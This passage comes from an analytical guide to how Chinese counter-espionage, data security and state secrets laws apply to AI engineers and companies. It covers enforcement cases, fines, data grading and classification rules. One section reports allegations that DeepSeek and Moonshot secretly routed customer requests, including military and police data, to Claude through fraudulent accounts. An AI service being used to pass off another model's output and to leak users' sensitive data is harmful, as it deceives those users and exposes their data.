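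As under the 1993 law, the state security organ one level up handles the review. The penalty continues in the meantime. Zhong Lun suggests asking the court to suspend it, which might help a company that has lost its licence more than a person detained for a short time. A foreigner whom the ministry deports cannot appeal, because Article 66 makes that decision final.

Article 68 allows appeals against penalties, compulsory measures and licensing decisions, but does not mention an officer's request for information. An engineer who thinks a question is improper can complain under Article 52 to a higher state security organ, a supervisory organ or the prosecutors, but it is unclear whether the engineer can appeal before a penalty or compulsory measure follows.

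None of this applies once the authorities treat the case as a crime. Cohen writes in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that investigators can hold a suspect incommunicado for six months before deciding whether to begin ordinary criminal proceedings. Espionage cases then proceed in what Cohen calls "blatant denial" of basic due process.

### The consultancy raids and the Astellas case

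The best-known enforcement came before the revised law took effect on 1 July 2023. Earlier that year, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due diligence company, and questioned staff at the consultancy Bain. They also took action against Capvision, a consultancy that connects clients with industry experts. Mondaq describes raids in which state security agencies worked with several other departments. According to Zhong Lun, the Suzhou state security bureau carried out one operation at the end of 2022.

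Capvision's business resembled the invented case of the grid engineer. According to Zhong Lun, some of its clients had close relationships with foreign governments, militaries and intelligence agencies, and its paid consultations covered defence, finance, energy and high technology. Some of the information included state secrets and intelligence, according to the guide. Zhong Lun reports that the firm was ordered to correct its conduct. The experts who sell such information risk heavier penalties because they hand it over.

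In March 2023 Chinese authorities detained a Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas. They formally arrested him that October, as Arab News' *China jails Japanese national for espionage* (2025) reports, and charged him in August 2024. On 16 July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage. He did not appeal, according to Pharma Japan's *Astellas Employee Did Not Appeal, Prison Sentence Finalized in China* (2025). The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* reports that China has detained 17 Japanese citizens on espionage charges since 2014.

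What the man did remains unknown. The Associated Press's *Chinese court sentences a Japanese man to more than 3 years* notes that no details emerged from the first hearing. The case of Dong Yuyu, an editor at the Party-run *Guangming Daily*, is just as opaque. A Beijing court sentenced Dong to seven years for espionage in November 2024 and refused to give the judgment to Dong's lawyer or family, according to JURIST's *China urged to release journalist after Beijing court upholds espionage sentence* (2025). A higher court upheld the sentence a year later.

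These cases show little about how the authorities use the new wording in Article 4(3). The consultancy raids and both detentions came before it took effect, so officials evidently had enough power without it. Without a judgment, outsiders cannot tell what kind of information led to a conviction.

### Engineers in the published cases

The state publishes more about Chinese engineers, mostly as warnings. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced a death sentence for a former assistant engineer at a research institute, surnamed Liu. According to Global Times' *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* (2025), Liu resented a missed promotion, copied a large amount of classified material before resigning, and tried to sell it to foreign intelligence agencies after running up debts trading shares. In a similar earlier case, Huang Yu, a researcher on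 a secret communications project, offered military codes to a foreign spy agency. South China Morning Post's *China reveals it executed scientist for spying in 2016* describes Huang as bitter about losing a place on the project.

An August 2026 case involved no such plot. A technician, also surnamed Huang, left a water resources design institute in 2012 with scans of classified maps on a personal hard drive. Eight years later, the authorities held Huang criminally responsible for failing to hand over or properly dispose of them, according to Global Times' *Former water resources technician prosecuted for retaining classified topographic maps* (2026).

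Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026) describes what may be the most useful case for an AI researcher. A scientist surnamed Zhang had worked on a classified project as a doctoral student in China. As a postdoctoral researcher abroad, Zhang signed a paid consulting contract with a supposed investment firm. The clients asked first about academic topics and then about the classified work, and Zhang disclosed some internal information. After moving back to China to work at a defence institute, Zhang grew suspicious following counter-espionage training, broke off contact and later told the employer. State security officers concluded that the clients were intelligence agents. They took no legal action, citing the fact that Zhang had come forward voluntarily, hadn't known who the clients were, had broken off contact and hadn't caused serious harm.

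The cases also involve people without technical jobs. Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases* (2026) covers a case the ministry described in November 2026, in which a supposed photographer paid an unemployed man 500 yuan per assignment to photograph border sites. The same month a publisher linked to the secrecy administration announced a death sentence for an official surnamed Ma, who had sold 35 classified items for more than a million yuan.

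In the published cases against Chinese citizens, the typical defendant had access to classified or military information and gave it to a foreign intelligence service, usually for money. None of the engineers worked on AI at a private company. But the published cases are a selected sample. Associated Press' *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026) notes that courts do not usually publish state security cases, while the ministry and the publisher increasingly publicize arrests. A researcher detained for ten days for emailing an unclassified file to a foreign colleague might never appear in the published cases.

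Zhu's case is probably a closer precedent than Liu's for an engineer at a private AI company who has no access to classified information. Zhu sold a commercial product to a foreign buyer, and the secrecy authorities assessed it as intelligence only after the sale.

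## The Data Security Law and demands for company data

The Data Security Law is meant to give companies more warning than Zhu had, by sorting data into grades in advance. It took effect on 1 September 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*. It also sets the fine for refusing to hand over data, and that fine also applies under Article 59 of the Counter-Espionage Law.

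### Ordinary, important and core data

Article 21, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm done if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or illegally obtained it. The top grade, "core national data", relates to national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Government departments and regions draw up catalogues of what counts as the next grade, "important data", which the law does not define. Everything else is ordinary data.

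Every company must keep its data secure, train its staff and respond to leaks (Articles 27 and 29). A company with important data must also put named people and an office in charge of security, assess its risks periodically and send its regulator a report on each assessment (Articles 27 and 30). The reports cover the type and amount of important data the company holds, so they give the regulator a rough inventory of that data.

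The grade matters most when data leaves the country. Under Article 31, operators of critical infrastructure follow the Cybersecurity Law when they export important data. Legislators amended that law in October 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Other companies follow rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes with other departments. Article 46 allows fines of up to 1 million yuan for individuals responsible for an illegal export.

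The duty to cooperate with police requests for data covers data of any grade, including a user's chat about a recipe.

### Training data, model weights and test logs

The national guide to identifying important data is an annex to standard GB/T 43697-2024, which took effect on 1 October 2024. CISTEC notes that the standard is a recommended one and that officials had been working on a separate standard for important data since 2021. The most specific rules for AI are local. Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* lists the data that companies in the city's pilot zones may not export without further steps, and includes a chapter on AI training data. The accompanying measures set out reference rules for grading data. Five departments run the system, including the city's state security and police bureaus.

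Training data can be important data under these rules. The list includes text, images and audio that could endanger national security, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Under the reference rules, personal information on more than 10 million people also counts as important data, as does sensitive personal information on more than 1 million. The threshold drops to 100,000 people if the sensitive information includes bank accounts, registered accounts, medical records or similar data. A popular chatbot's stored conversations could easily pass one of these thresholds, whether or not the company trains on them.

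It is less clear whether model weights are important data. The list's AI chapter counts "high-value sensitive data" from research and development as important if it bears on the industry's competitiveness, and its examples include source code, "foundation model data" (基础模型数据) and "test data" (测试数据). Weights could be foundation model data in the ordinary sense, but the notes to the chapter limit it to exports of training data, which they define as the input samples used to train a model. The chapter on self-driving cars expressly lists "algorithm parameters" and the AI chapter does not, which is some evidence that the AI chapter doesn't cover weights. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many models for anyone to download, which would be hard to explain if all weights were important data.

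The reference rules also treat algorithm source code, "key component data" and control programs from AI services as important data if they may affect national security or the public interest. The unreleased weights of a model built for the police might well qualify.

The case that evaluation logs qualify is probably stronger than the case for weights, because the chapter names "test data" and mentions product testing. But the same limit to training data applies, and "test data" could mean the questions put to a model rather than its answers. A log showing how to get a model to explain pathogen production could also qualify because of the harm a leak might do. An engineer who needs a firm answer would have to ask the company's data security officer, and the company might have to ask the district authorities.

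The Beijing list does not cover core data, which the measures leave to stricter rules, and the reference rules do not apply to state secrets.

### The duty to hand over data

Article 35 applies when the police or state security organs need data to safeguard national security or investigate crime. They must follow "strict approval procedures" under "relevant State provisions", and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. The article does not mention military intelligence, the Cyberspace Administration or the central bank, which would have to rely on other powers.

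Article 36 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies unless the Chinese authorities approve. If an American court ordered a Chinese AI company to produce chat logs from a server in Hangzhou, the company would need permission first. The article does not cover sending data to a foreign company or researcher, although the export rules and the Counter-Espionage Law might.

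The main fines are these:

| Article | Conduct | Company | Individuals directly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Failing in the duties on security, leaks or risk assessment | Warning; possible fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | Possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| 45 | The same, after refusing to correct it or with serious consequences such as a large leak | 500,000 to 2 million yuan; possible suspension or loss of licences | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
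| 45 | Violating the rules on core data and endangering national sovereignty, security or development interests | 2 million to 10 million yuan; possible suspension or loss of licences | None specified, short of a crime |
| 48 | Refusing to cooperate with a demand under Article 35 | Warning and 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| 48 | Giving data to foreign courts or police without approval | Possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan | Possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
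| 48 | The same, with serious consequences | 1 million to 5 million yuan; possible suspension or loss of licences | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |

Article 48 is clearer than the National Intelligence Law because it punishes refusal itself, without requiring proof of obstruction. The fine also appears to be mandatory, whereas Article 45 leaves the first level of fines to the regulator's discretion. But 500,000 yuan is a small fine for a large AI company, and a company can be fined ten times as much for helping a foreign court as for refusing the Chinese police. Article 48 does not provide for detention or for suspending a company that refuses.

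### A demand for one user's conversations

Suppose a city's state security bureau wants six months of a physicist's conversations with a chatbot. The physicist has been writing to a foreign institute, and the officers do not explain what they suspect.

Article 35 does not specify who has to sign the approval. According to a note to DigiChina's *Translation* of the 2020 draft, the draft outlined the procedure without detailing it, and the final text did not add the missing detail. Article 35 does not require a judge or oblige the officers to show the company anything. The "relevant State provisions" might be public rules or an internal document. If the bureau is investigating espionage, the company is in a better position because the Counter-Espionage Law's clearer rules on approval and paperwork apply. It is therefore most useful for the company's lawyers to ask which law the officers are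 using.

The officers would probably deal with the company's management, legal department or data security officer first. Someone, likely an engineer with access to the database, then has to find the account and export the messages. The engineer may know only an account number and a date range.

Article 35 binds individuals as well as organisations, and Article 48 fines managers and "other directly responsible personnel". An engineer who refuses to run the search could fall into the second group, though much depends on whether anybody else can do the work. If a colleague exports the messages instead, the company has cooperated and there is little reason to fine the engineer, who is more likely to have trouble with the employer. If only the engineer has access, the refusal means that the company has also failed to comply. The managers then risk fines themselves and have a strong reason to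 put pressure on the engineer.

An employee who objects can ask a manager to reassign the task, but that does not help the user. Asking the legal department to check the request may help the user more, because Article 35 covers only data that is necessary for the investigation. The lawyers might get six months of messages reduced to two weeks, or get other people's names removed. They could also ask for the request in writing. None of this is a refusal, so it should not lead to penalties under Article 48 unless the officers decide that the company is stalling.

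Article 12 lets anyone report a violation of the Data Security Law and requires the department that receives the report to keep the person's details confidential. Article 50 provides for sanctions against officials with data security duties who abuse their powers. However, Article 6 makes the police and state security organs regulators of data security within their own fields, so a complaint about the bureau could end up with the bureau or the organ above it. The law has no procedure for withholding the data while the complaint is pending, and it does not require anyone to tell the physicist.

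Article 35 covers obtaining data, so it gives little support to an officer who wants a company to build a permanent search tool. The Cybersecurity Law is a better basis for that request, because Article 28 of its original 2016 text required network operators to give the police and state security organs technical support in national security and criminal cases.

### Alibaba, Tencent and the loan data

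Large companies have sometimes resisted official requests for data. In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to share customers' loan records with Baihang, a credit-scoring company the central bank launched in 2018. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2019) reproduces part of the article. The central bank wanted a system that would cover 460 million people with no formal credit history. It first revoked permission for the two groups' own credit-scoring schemes, then made their affiliates shareholders in Baihang, with stakes of 8% each.

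The report relied on two people familiar with the project. One, a Baihang employee, said only three of the eight companies with such stakes had agreed to supply data. The other, a former Tencent employee, confirmed that neither group was sharing its loan transactions. "Refusing" may be slightly too strong a word. According to China Banking News, a Baihang executive told a Chinese newspaper that talks with both groups were continuing and that they had settled some product types.

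Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, partly gave in two years later. Zhang (2021), in *Ant Group Lending Platform Huabei Resumes Sending Credit Data to PBOC*, reports that Ant's consumer lender Huabei began sending the central bank's own credit system monthly figures on users' credit limits, borrowing and repayments, but withheld what users bought and when. Huabei had reported to this system from 2015 until 2018. Sources attributed the break to changes in Ant's ownership structure, so it may not have been an act of defiance.

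By then Ant had little bargaining power. Regulators had halted its $37 billion share listing the year before (Euronews, 2021) and told 14 internet companies to overhaul their financial businesses. The central bank issued new *Measures for the Administration of Credit Reporting Services* the same month.

The central bank later ordered more than a dozen companies, including Tencent and Meituan, to share user data with the credit-scoring companies Baihang and Pudao. Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says* reports that some of them resisted this too. In June 2024, Caixin (2024) described Baihang as restructuring, partly because of "insufficient shareholder support". Its founding shareholders had evidently never fully backed the project. None of these accounts mentions a fine for withholding data.

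This is good evidence that Chinese companies can stall a government body for years when valuable data is at stake, but much weaker evidence that a company would resist a demand for the physicist's messages. The central bank was not investigating a threat to national security, and it wanted the companies' main commercial asset for a scheme that would help their competitors. One user's conversations have almost no commercial value. A company could gain only the user's trust by fighting over them, and the user would probably never find out.

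### The Didi fine

The Cyberspace Administration opened a cybersecurity review of Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, on 2 July 2021, reportedly after Didi ignored official warnings to delay its listing on an American stock exchange. A year later, the regulator fined the company 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each.

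*Translation* (Webster, 2022) provides an English version of the regulator's decision on Didi and its explanation. Most of the 16 violations concerned excessive collection of personal information, including 107 million facial recognition records of passengers and almost 12 million screenshots from users' phones. The regulator also accused Didi of refusing clear instructions, "feigning compliance" and maliciously evading supervision. It kept the details of Didi's national security violations secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fine was for mishandling data and how much was for defying the regulator.

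Didi's fine was about 800 times the 10 million yuan maximum in Article 45 of the Data Security Law. The regulator cited that law among others, but a fine this large makes sense only under the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of annual revenue. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the amount at more than 4% of Didi's revenue.

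A company deciding whether to resist a demand for data will probably think of Didi before the 500,000 yuan fine, although Didi's case was not about refusing to give data to the police and does not show how Article 48 works in practice. A security body that meets resistance can mention the matter to other regulators, and almost every large technology company has some violation they could pursue. The Didi decision named only the two top executives as responsible, so an engineer who worked on the software that collected the data had more to fear from the fine's effect on the company than from being punished personally.

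### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began investigating two Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, over data that had apparently gone to the United States, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. A 154-page report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, prompted the investigation.

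Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that both companies secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges as training data. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

Some of the requests came from the Chinese state, sent by customers who thought they were using a Chinese model. According to Anthropic, a Moonshot user who was probably affiliated with the military uploaded surveillance data on one person from a network of hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. An engineer working for a large state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and live passwords. DeepSeek allegedly passed on requests from engineers building a case management system for a city's police, including a tool that used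 national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

The regulator summoned all seven Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused, then concentrated on these two because of the examples in the report. It did not focus on Alibaba, which Anthropic accused of by far the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reports that officials had questioned staff at both companies and that the regulator had not decided on a penalty as of 22 September. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language summary (2026) of the reporting, officials visited both offices to find out how serious the leak was, and the inquiry arose from fears that the companies had exposed military, police and corporate data to the Americans. The regulator therefore seems to care more about the data the companies gave away than about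 the copying of an American model.

Article 36 would not apply, because Anthropic is neither a court nor a law enforcement body. The case would depend more on whether the forwarded requests contained important data. The Chengdu surveillance data very likely included such data, and if so, sending it abroad without an assessment would violate Article 31. Even for ordinary data, the regulator could impose fines under Article 45 for breaching the duties to keep data secure and deal with leaks.

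Engineers are more exposed here than in the Didi case. The engineer who wrote the code that selected which requests to forward could count as "directly responsible", along with the managers who approved it. Article 44 lets regulators call in individuals as well as companies for talks about serious data risks. The engineer may not have known that a request contained military footage, and the Data Security Law does not make clear whether this would be a defence.

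## The 2024 State Secrets Law and who it binds inside a tech company

State secrets are covered by the State Secrets Law, not by the Data Security Law's grades. The State Secrets Law forbids everyone in China to leak them, but it places much heavier restrictions on people whose jobs involve handling them. Two engineers at the same company can therefore have very different freedom to change jobs or travel abroad.

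China's legislature passed the current version of the State Secrets Law on 27 February 2024. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that it passed after two readings instead of the usual three, and that it keeps the old, broad definition of a state secret. Two later documents supply much of the working detail. The State Council's implementing regulation, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), has been in force since 1 September 2024, and the national secrecy administration's classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), have been in force since 1 May 2025.

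### How something becomes a state secret

Under Article 2, a state secret is a matter that relates to national security and interests, has been classified by legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited number of people for a limited time. Article 13 lists the eligible subjects: major state decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, state security work, and criminal investigations. The secrecy administration can add others, and a political party's secrets can also qualify. In every case, the information qualifies only if a leak could harm the country's security or interests.

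AI research falls within science and technology, but an unpublished training method is not a state secret if nobody has classified it. The classification requirement is an employee's best protection under the State Secrets Law, although the crime of passing "intelligence" abroad does not require the material to be classified.

The law has three levels of secrecy, set out here from NPC Observer's copy of the text:

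| Level | Harm a leak would do | Usual maximum period | Bodies that can classify new matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
| Highly secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city |
| Secret (秘密) | Some | 10 years | Central, provincial and city |

A private AI company cannot classify a new matter as a state secret on its own authority. A government body can give it that power in writing, usually for up to five years, if the company often produces state secrets or does classified work for that body. "Often" means an average of at least six new secrets a year over the previous three years.

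The employee who handles a document proposes its classification level, time limit and list of permitted readers, and a designated classification officer then approves them. The written record must name both people and the basis for the decision. The basis is normally a catalogue of secret matters for the sector, which the secrecy administration issues alone or with the responsible ministry. The Central Military Commission issues the catalogues for military matters.

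Employees may not be able to read the catalogue that applies to them. The authorities only have to publish it "within the relevant scope", and its contents can be secret. One public example, the natural resources ministry's *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定* (2020), covers surveying and mapping. Its lowest level of secrecy includes matters whose leak would harm the sector's core technology or the protection of its intellectual property, as well as social stability. A similar test for AI could cover much unreleased research. Beijing Dadi Law Firm's *2024年7月に公布された主な法規* (2024) advises Japanese companies to work out for themselves whether their business involves state secrets, and singles out the defence and high-technology industries.

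The 2025 rules require organisations to keep classification minimal and precise, in the same words as the provisional rules of 2014. The 2025 rules also prohibit classifying certain matters as state secrets, including trade secrets, personal privacy, information that is already lawfully public and anything that the public needs to know widely. On paper, a company therefore cannot classify a test result as a state secret just because the result is embarrassing.

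Officials probably classify too much. The rules provide for discipline if too much or too little classification has serious consequences, but a leak is much easier to notice than a document that should have been open. When organisations disagree about a document, they must protect it at the highest level that any of them claims until the dispute ends. The implementing regulation lets organisations object to a classification but gives individual employees no such procedure, so an engineer who thinks a label is wrong has to persuade the employer to object.

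Material can also be restricted before its classification is final. If a matter seems to meet the legal test but no catalogue lists it, the organisation must propose a classification level, start protecting the material and report it within ten working days. The secrecy department then has another ten working days to decide.

Under a separate rule for large datasets, data that is harmless in small amounts may become a state secret once it is combined and reaches a certain precision or scale. If no catalogue covers the combined data, the organisation must protect it and ask the responsible central body for a decision. An AI team that merges satellite images, road records and mobile phone locations could fall under this rule even if it has never received a classified file.

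### Work on a classified contract

Most state secrets at an AI company probably come from its customers. When an organisation works on a matter that someone else has classified, Article 18 requires it to give any resulting material that needs classifying the same level. The rules call this derived classification (派生定密), and the company needs no classification authority to do it.

Under the implementing regulation, new material inherits the original secret's classification level, time limit and permitted readers if it is identical to the secret, involves a part marked as the secret point (密点), or summarises, compiles or spells out the secret. It also inherits them if the original classifier expressly requires it.

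If a military customer classifies the distance at which a drone must recognise a vehicle, an engineer's report on whether the model achieves that distance contains the secret and takes the same classification level. Code that loads image files for the same project reveals nothing about the distance, and under the 2025 rules organisations should not classify such material.

For classified research projects, the rules require organisations to mark the secret points wherever they can identify them. This helps an engineer tell which pages of a notebook are secret. Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, welcomes the idea because one secret sentence no longer has to make a whole document secret. But the 2024 law merely permits organisations to mark these points where conditions allow, and if a customer finds it easier to classify the whole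 specification, the engineer has to guess which parts are secret.

Documents should carry a mark showing the secrecy level and the time limit, separated by a star. If a document can't be marked, whoever classified it must notify the people allowed to read it in writing. An engineer on a properly run project should therefore know which documents are secret.

### How an employee becomes classified personnel

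Article 43 defines classified personnel by their post and ranks them as core, important or general according to how much secret material the post involves. Nanchang Hangkong University's 2018 rules match these ranks to the top secret, highly secret and secret levels. Article 43 is not limited to government staff, although Geotechnopolit describes the restrictions as applying to them. A private company with a weapons contract will also have classified posts.

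The employer's personnel department must vet candidates before they start in such a post. Candidates have to answer truthfully, and their former employers and schools have to cooperate. The police and state security organs can help if the employer asks. Periodic vetting continues after the appointment.

The law requires good "political quality" and character without defining them. The university's rules are one example of what these terms can mean. Its vetting covers political views, main social relationships and contacts with foreigners. It rejects anyone with foreign nationality, foreign permanent residence or a long-term foreign residence permit, and anyone who has taken part in protests or strikes against the Party and the state. These are one university's rules, but an AI researcher who returned to China with an American green card might well fail a similar check elsewhere.

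Successful candidates for classified posts must complete secrecy training and sign a pledge. An employee who has done neither is very unlikely to hold such a post. The confidentiality agreement that most technology companies give new staff is a different document, which usually protects trade secrets.

Article 45 requires classified personnel to get approval for every trip abroad. The employer's personnel and secrecy offices give an opinion, and whoever has authority over the employee's appointment or foreign travel decides. The authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. The employee also needs secrecy training before travelling and must report on relevant events abroad. The State Secrets Law does not require this approval for staff outside classified posts, though other travel controls may affect them.

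Article 43 provides for treatment or compensation when secrecy restrictions harm people's lawful interests. The legislature added this provision in 2024, but neither the law nor the implementing regulation specifies an amount.

### Leaving a classified post

Classified personnel who resign or change posts enter a cooling-off period, during which Article 46 prohibits them from taking jobs or leaving the country "in violation of rules". The 2010 law mentioned only jobs. The new wording still allows trips that follow the rules, so Geotechnopolit goes further than the text when it interprets the article as a ban on foreign travel until the period ends.

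Before leaving, the employee attends a reminder interview, signs another pledge, and returns all secret documents and equipment. The employer cancels the employee's access to classified systems and sets the length of the cooling-off period, which neither the revised law nor the implementing regulation specifies.

The best available figures come from Xie (2021), in *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制*, a law journal article that reports the national secrecy administration's requirements:

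| Rank | Cooling-off period |
|---|---|
| Core | 2 to 3 years |
| Important | 1 to 2 years |
| General | 6 months |

These figures predate the 2024 revision, so an employee should check them with the employer. The employer chooses the period within each range. Xie criticises this because companies can use a public duty to stop staff from joining competitors, and tend to choose the longest period and a long list of forbidden employers. It is also unclear whether an employee who disputes the period should take action against the company or the secrecy department.

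Xie's main example is Zhang Xiaoping, who left a state rocket-engine institute in Xi'an for a private company in 2018. Zhang's annual pay reportedly rose from 120,000 yuan to a million. The institute said Zhang was important classified personnel with a two-year cooling-off period, and asked a labour arbitration commission to order Zhang to return and serve it there. Xie thinks the institute misunderstood the system, because people can serve the period after leaving their employer. The Civil Servant Law bars officials in classified posts from resigning until the period is over, but company engineers are not civil servants.

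Staff who leave for other work must tell the employer where they are going, according to Xie. The employer then asks the secrecy department in the city where the person is registered for social insurance to manage the rest of the period, with help from the labour authorities and the police. Under Article 46, employers must report serious violations to the secrecy department, which can take measures with other authorities. The implementing regulation requires the same when classified personnel leave without permission.

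The duty to keep the secret lasts as long as the matter remains secret, which can be decades after the cooling-off period ends.

### Secrecy qualifications

Article 41 requires a company to obtain a secrecy qualification before it researches or produces weapons, integrates classified information systems, builds classified military facilities, or makes, copies, repairs or destroys secret documents and storage devices. An AI company needs the qualification to help design a missile guidance system, but normally would not need it to sell an ordinary chatbot subscription to a city government. For other classified work, a company must be able to protect secrets but does not need the formal qualification.

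Under the implementing regulation, a company can qualify for classified work only if it has existed in China for at least a year and the people doing the work are Chinese nationals, unless state rules provide otherwise. The company must have no criminal record and no leak in the past year. It also needs a secrecy office or dedicated staff, suitable premises and equipment, and the professional ability to do the work. Once qualified, it must inspect itself every year and may not subcontract classified work to a company that lacks the appropriate qualification.

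The company's qualification does not make all its staff classified personnel. The company decides which posts are classified, so it can keep a military project in one locked office and leave everyone else's posts unclassified.

Under Article 60, the secrecy department can order a company to correct violations, warn or publicly criticise it, and confiscate illegal gains. In worse cases it can suspend the company's classified work, or downgrade or revoke its qualification. The article does not provide for a fine, but for a company that depends on defence contracts, revocation would matter much more than the fines in the Data Security Law. The grounds for revocation include a major leak, obstructing an inspection, and failing to act on a leak or report it on time. Organisations must report a leak within 24 hours. A manager who learns that an engineer may have talked about a secret project therefore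 has a strong commercial reason to report the engineer quickly.

### Work secrets

Article 64 also protects some information that is not a state secret. Organisations must take necessary measures to protect information that they produce or obtain in performing their functions and that would cause "certain adverse effects" if leaked. Separate rules on work secrets govern these measures.

The October 2023 draft defined work secrets more specifically than the final law. It covered information whose leak would hinder an organisation's normal functions or adversely affect national security or the public interest, and it required organisations to designate such information as work secrets. The final text replaced this list of harms with a vaguer phrase, dropped the explicit designation requirement, and left the details to future rules. An employee would have had a better chance of recognising a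 work secret under the draft.

Foreign businesses disliked the term. Geotechnopolit, who thinks foreigners generally exaggerate China's security laws, accepts that the term created more ambiguity and that the businesses' concerns are valid. Companies may find it harder to get ordinary information from officials, and future rules could extend the duty to the public.

Geotechnopolit argues that the concept of "work secrets" applies mainly to officials. The Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required them to keep such secrets, and the United States has a similar category, "controlled unclassified information". Geotechnopolit also argues that the 2024 law's vague wording is a common drafting technique that leaves room for later rules.

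Geotechnopolit's reading is mostly right, but "organisations" here can cover more than state bodies. Article 7 uses the same term for state organs and other entities that handle state secrets, which can include a company with a classified contract. A stronger argument for the reading is that Article 64 concerns information from the performance of "functions" (职能), a word that suits a ministry better than a business. Article 64 would not normally cover an AI company's internal test results, but it could cover a police department's unpublished plan to buy the company's software. The department would probably put a confidentiality clause in the contract.

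The implementing regulation also sets limited consequences for leaking work secrets. It provides for discipline in serious cases, and only for managers and others directly responsible. It does not create a fine or detention. Other laws, however, require every citizen to keep "intelligence work secrets" and "counter-espionage work secrets."

A search found none of the separate national rules promised in Article 64. *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), Henan province's secrecy rules, in force since February 2026, require organisations to protect work secrets under "relevant state provisions" but do not name any. This suggests that no public rules existed when Henan wrote its own, though the authorities could have circulated some internally. Henan also requires organisations to treat declassified material as a work secret if it meets the conditions, so they may not be free to publish material once it stops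 being a state secret.

### Discipline and criminal penalties

The penalties for individuals in the State Secrets Law itself are fairly mild. Article 57 lists violations such as copying secrets illegally, mentioning them in private messages or storing them on an ordinary computer. Violators face discipline and confiscation of illegal gains. If formal discipline does not apply to someone, as may happen at a private company, the secrecy department presses the employer to deal with them. The power to detain people in minor cases comes from the Counter-Espionage Law.

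Secrecy departments can question people, read documents, and register and hold equipment during an investigation. Regulations had already given them these powers in 2014, according to Geotechnopolit.

Under the secrecy administration's *泄密案件查处办法*, which took effect in 2018, a leak includes more than telling someone a secret. It also occurs when a secret leaves the group of people allowed to know it and nobody can prove that outsiders did not learn it, or when someone sends a secret over the internet without the required protection. An engineer who pastes a secret specification into an online chatbot to get a summary has therefore leaked it, even if no human reads the conversation.

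Serious cases fall under the Criminal Law, mainly these two articles:

| Article | Conduct | Ordinary sentence | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing state secrets or intelligence for a body or person outside mainland China | 5 to 10 years | Up to 5 years, or a lighter penalty, in minor cases; 10 years to life in especially serious ones |
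| 398 | Leaking state secrets, intentionally or by negligence, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years, or short-term detention | 3 to 7 years in especially serious circumstances |

Article 113 also allows the death penalty for the worst cases under Article 111. Article 398 covers officials, and its second paragraph extends it to everyone else, whom courts punish according to the circumstances.

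The two articles differ mainly in who receives the information. Article 398 covers only state secrets, while Article 111 also covers "intelligence", which the Supreme People's Court defined in 2001 broadly enough to include unclassified national security matters. An employee can therefore go to prison for sending a file with no secrecy mark to a foreign research institute, but Article 398 would not apply if the employee gave the same file to a friend in Shanghai.

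The court's interpretation bases sentences on the secrecy level of the material. Providing one top secret item abroad normally brings ten years to life in prison, and one highly secret item brings five to ten years. A single item at the lowest level, or intelligence, normally counts as a minor case with a maximum of five years. The 18-month sentence for Zhu, who sold the rice seeds, fits this scale. Courts can impose longer sentences if the harm is serious.

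Under the same interpretation, a person who provides material with no secrecy mark abroad can still violate Article 111 if they knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests. Once a case is under way, the secrecy department has 30 days to assess the material and can take another 30 if needed, not counting time for expert advice. The implementing regulation does not let an employee request such an assessment before sending a file.

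### Three situations at one company

A hypothetical AI company in Hangzhou runs a public chatbot and also has a weapons research qualification. Its one military contract is for software that recognises vehicles in drone footage. The customer has classified the performance requirements at the lowest level for ten years from March 2025.

**A researcher on the chatbot** has not been vetted and has not signed a secrecy pledge. The State Secrets Law does not require the researcher to get approval for a holiday in Japan or wait out a cooling-off period after resigning, although a non-compete agreement might restrict the next job. The researcher's test logs are not state secrets because nobody has classified them, but they could still count as intelligence if they concerned national security and the researcher sent them abroad.

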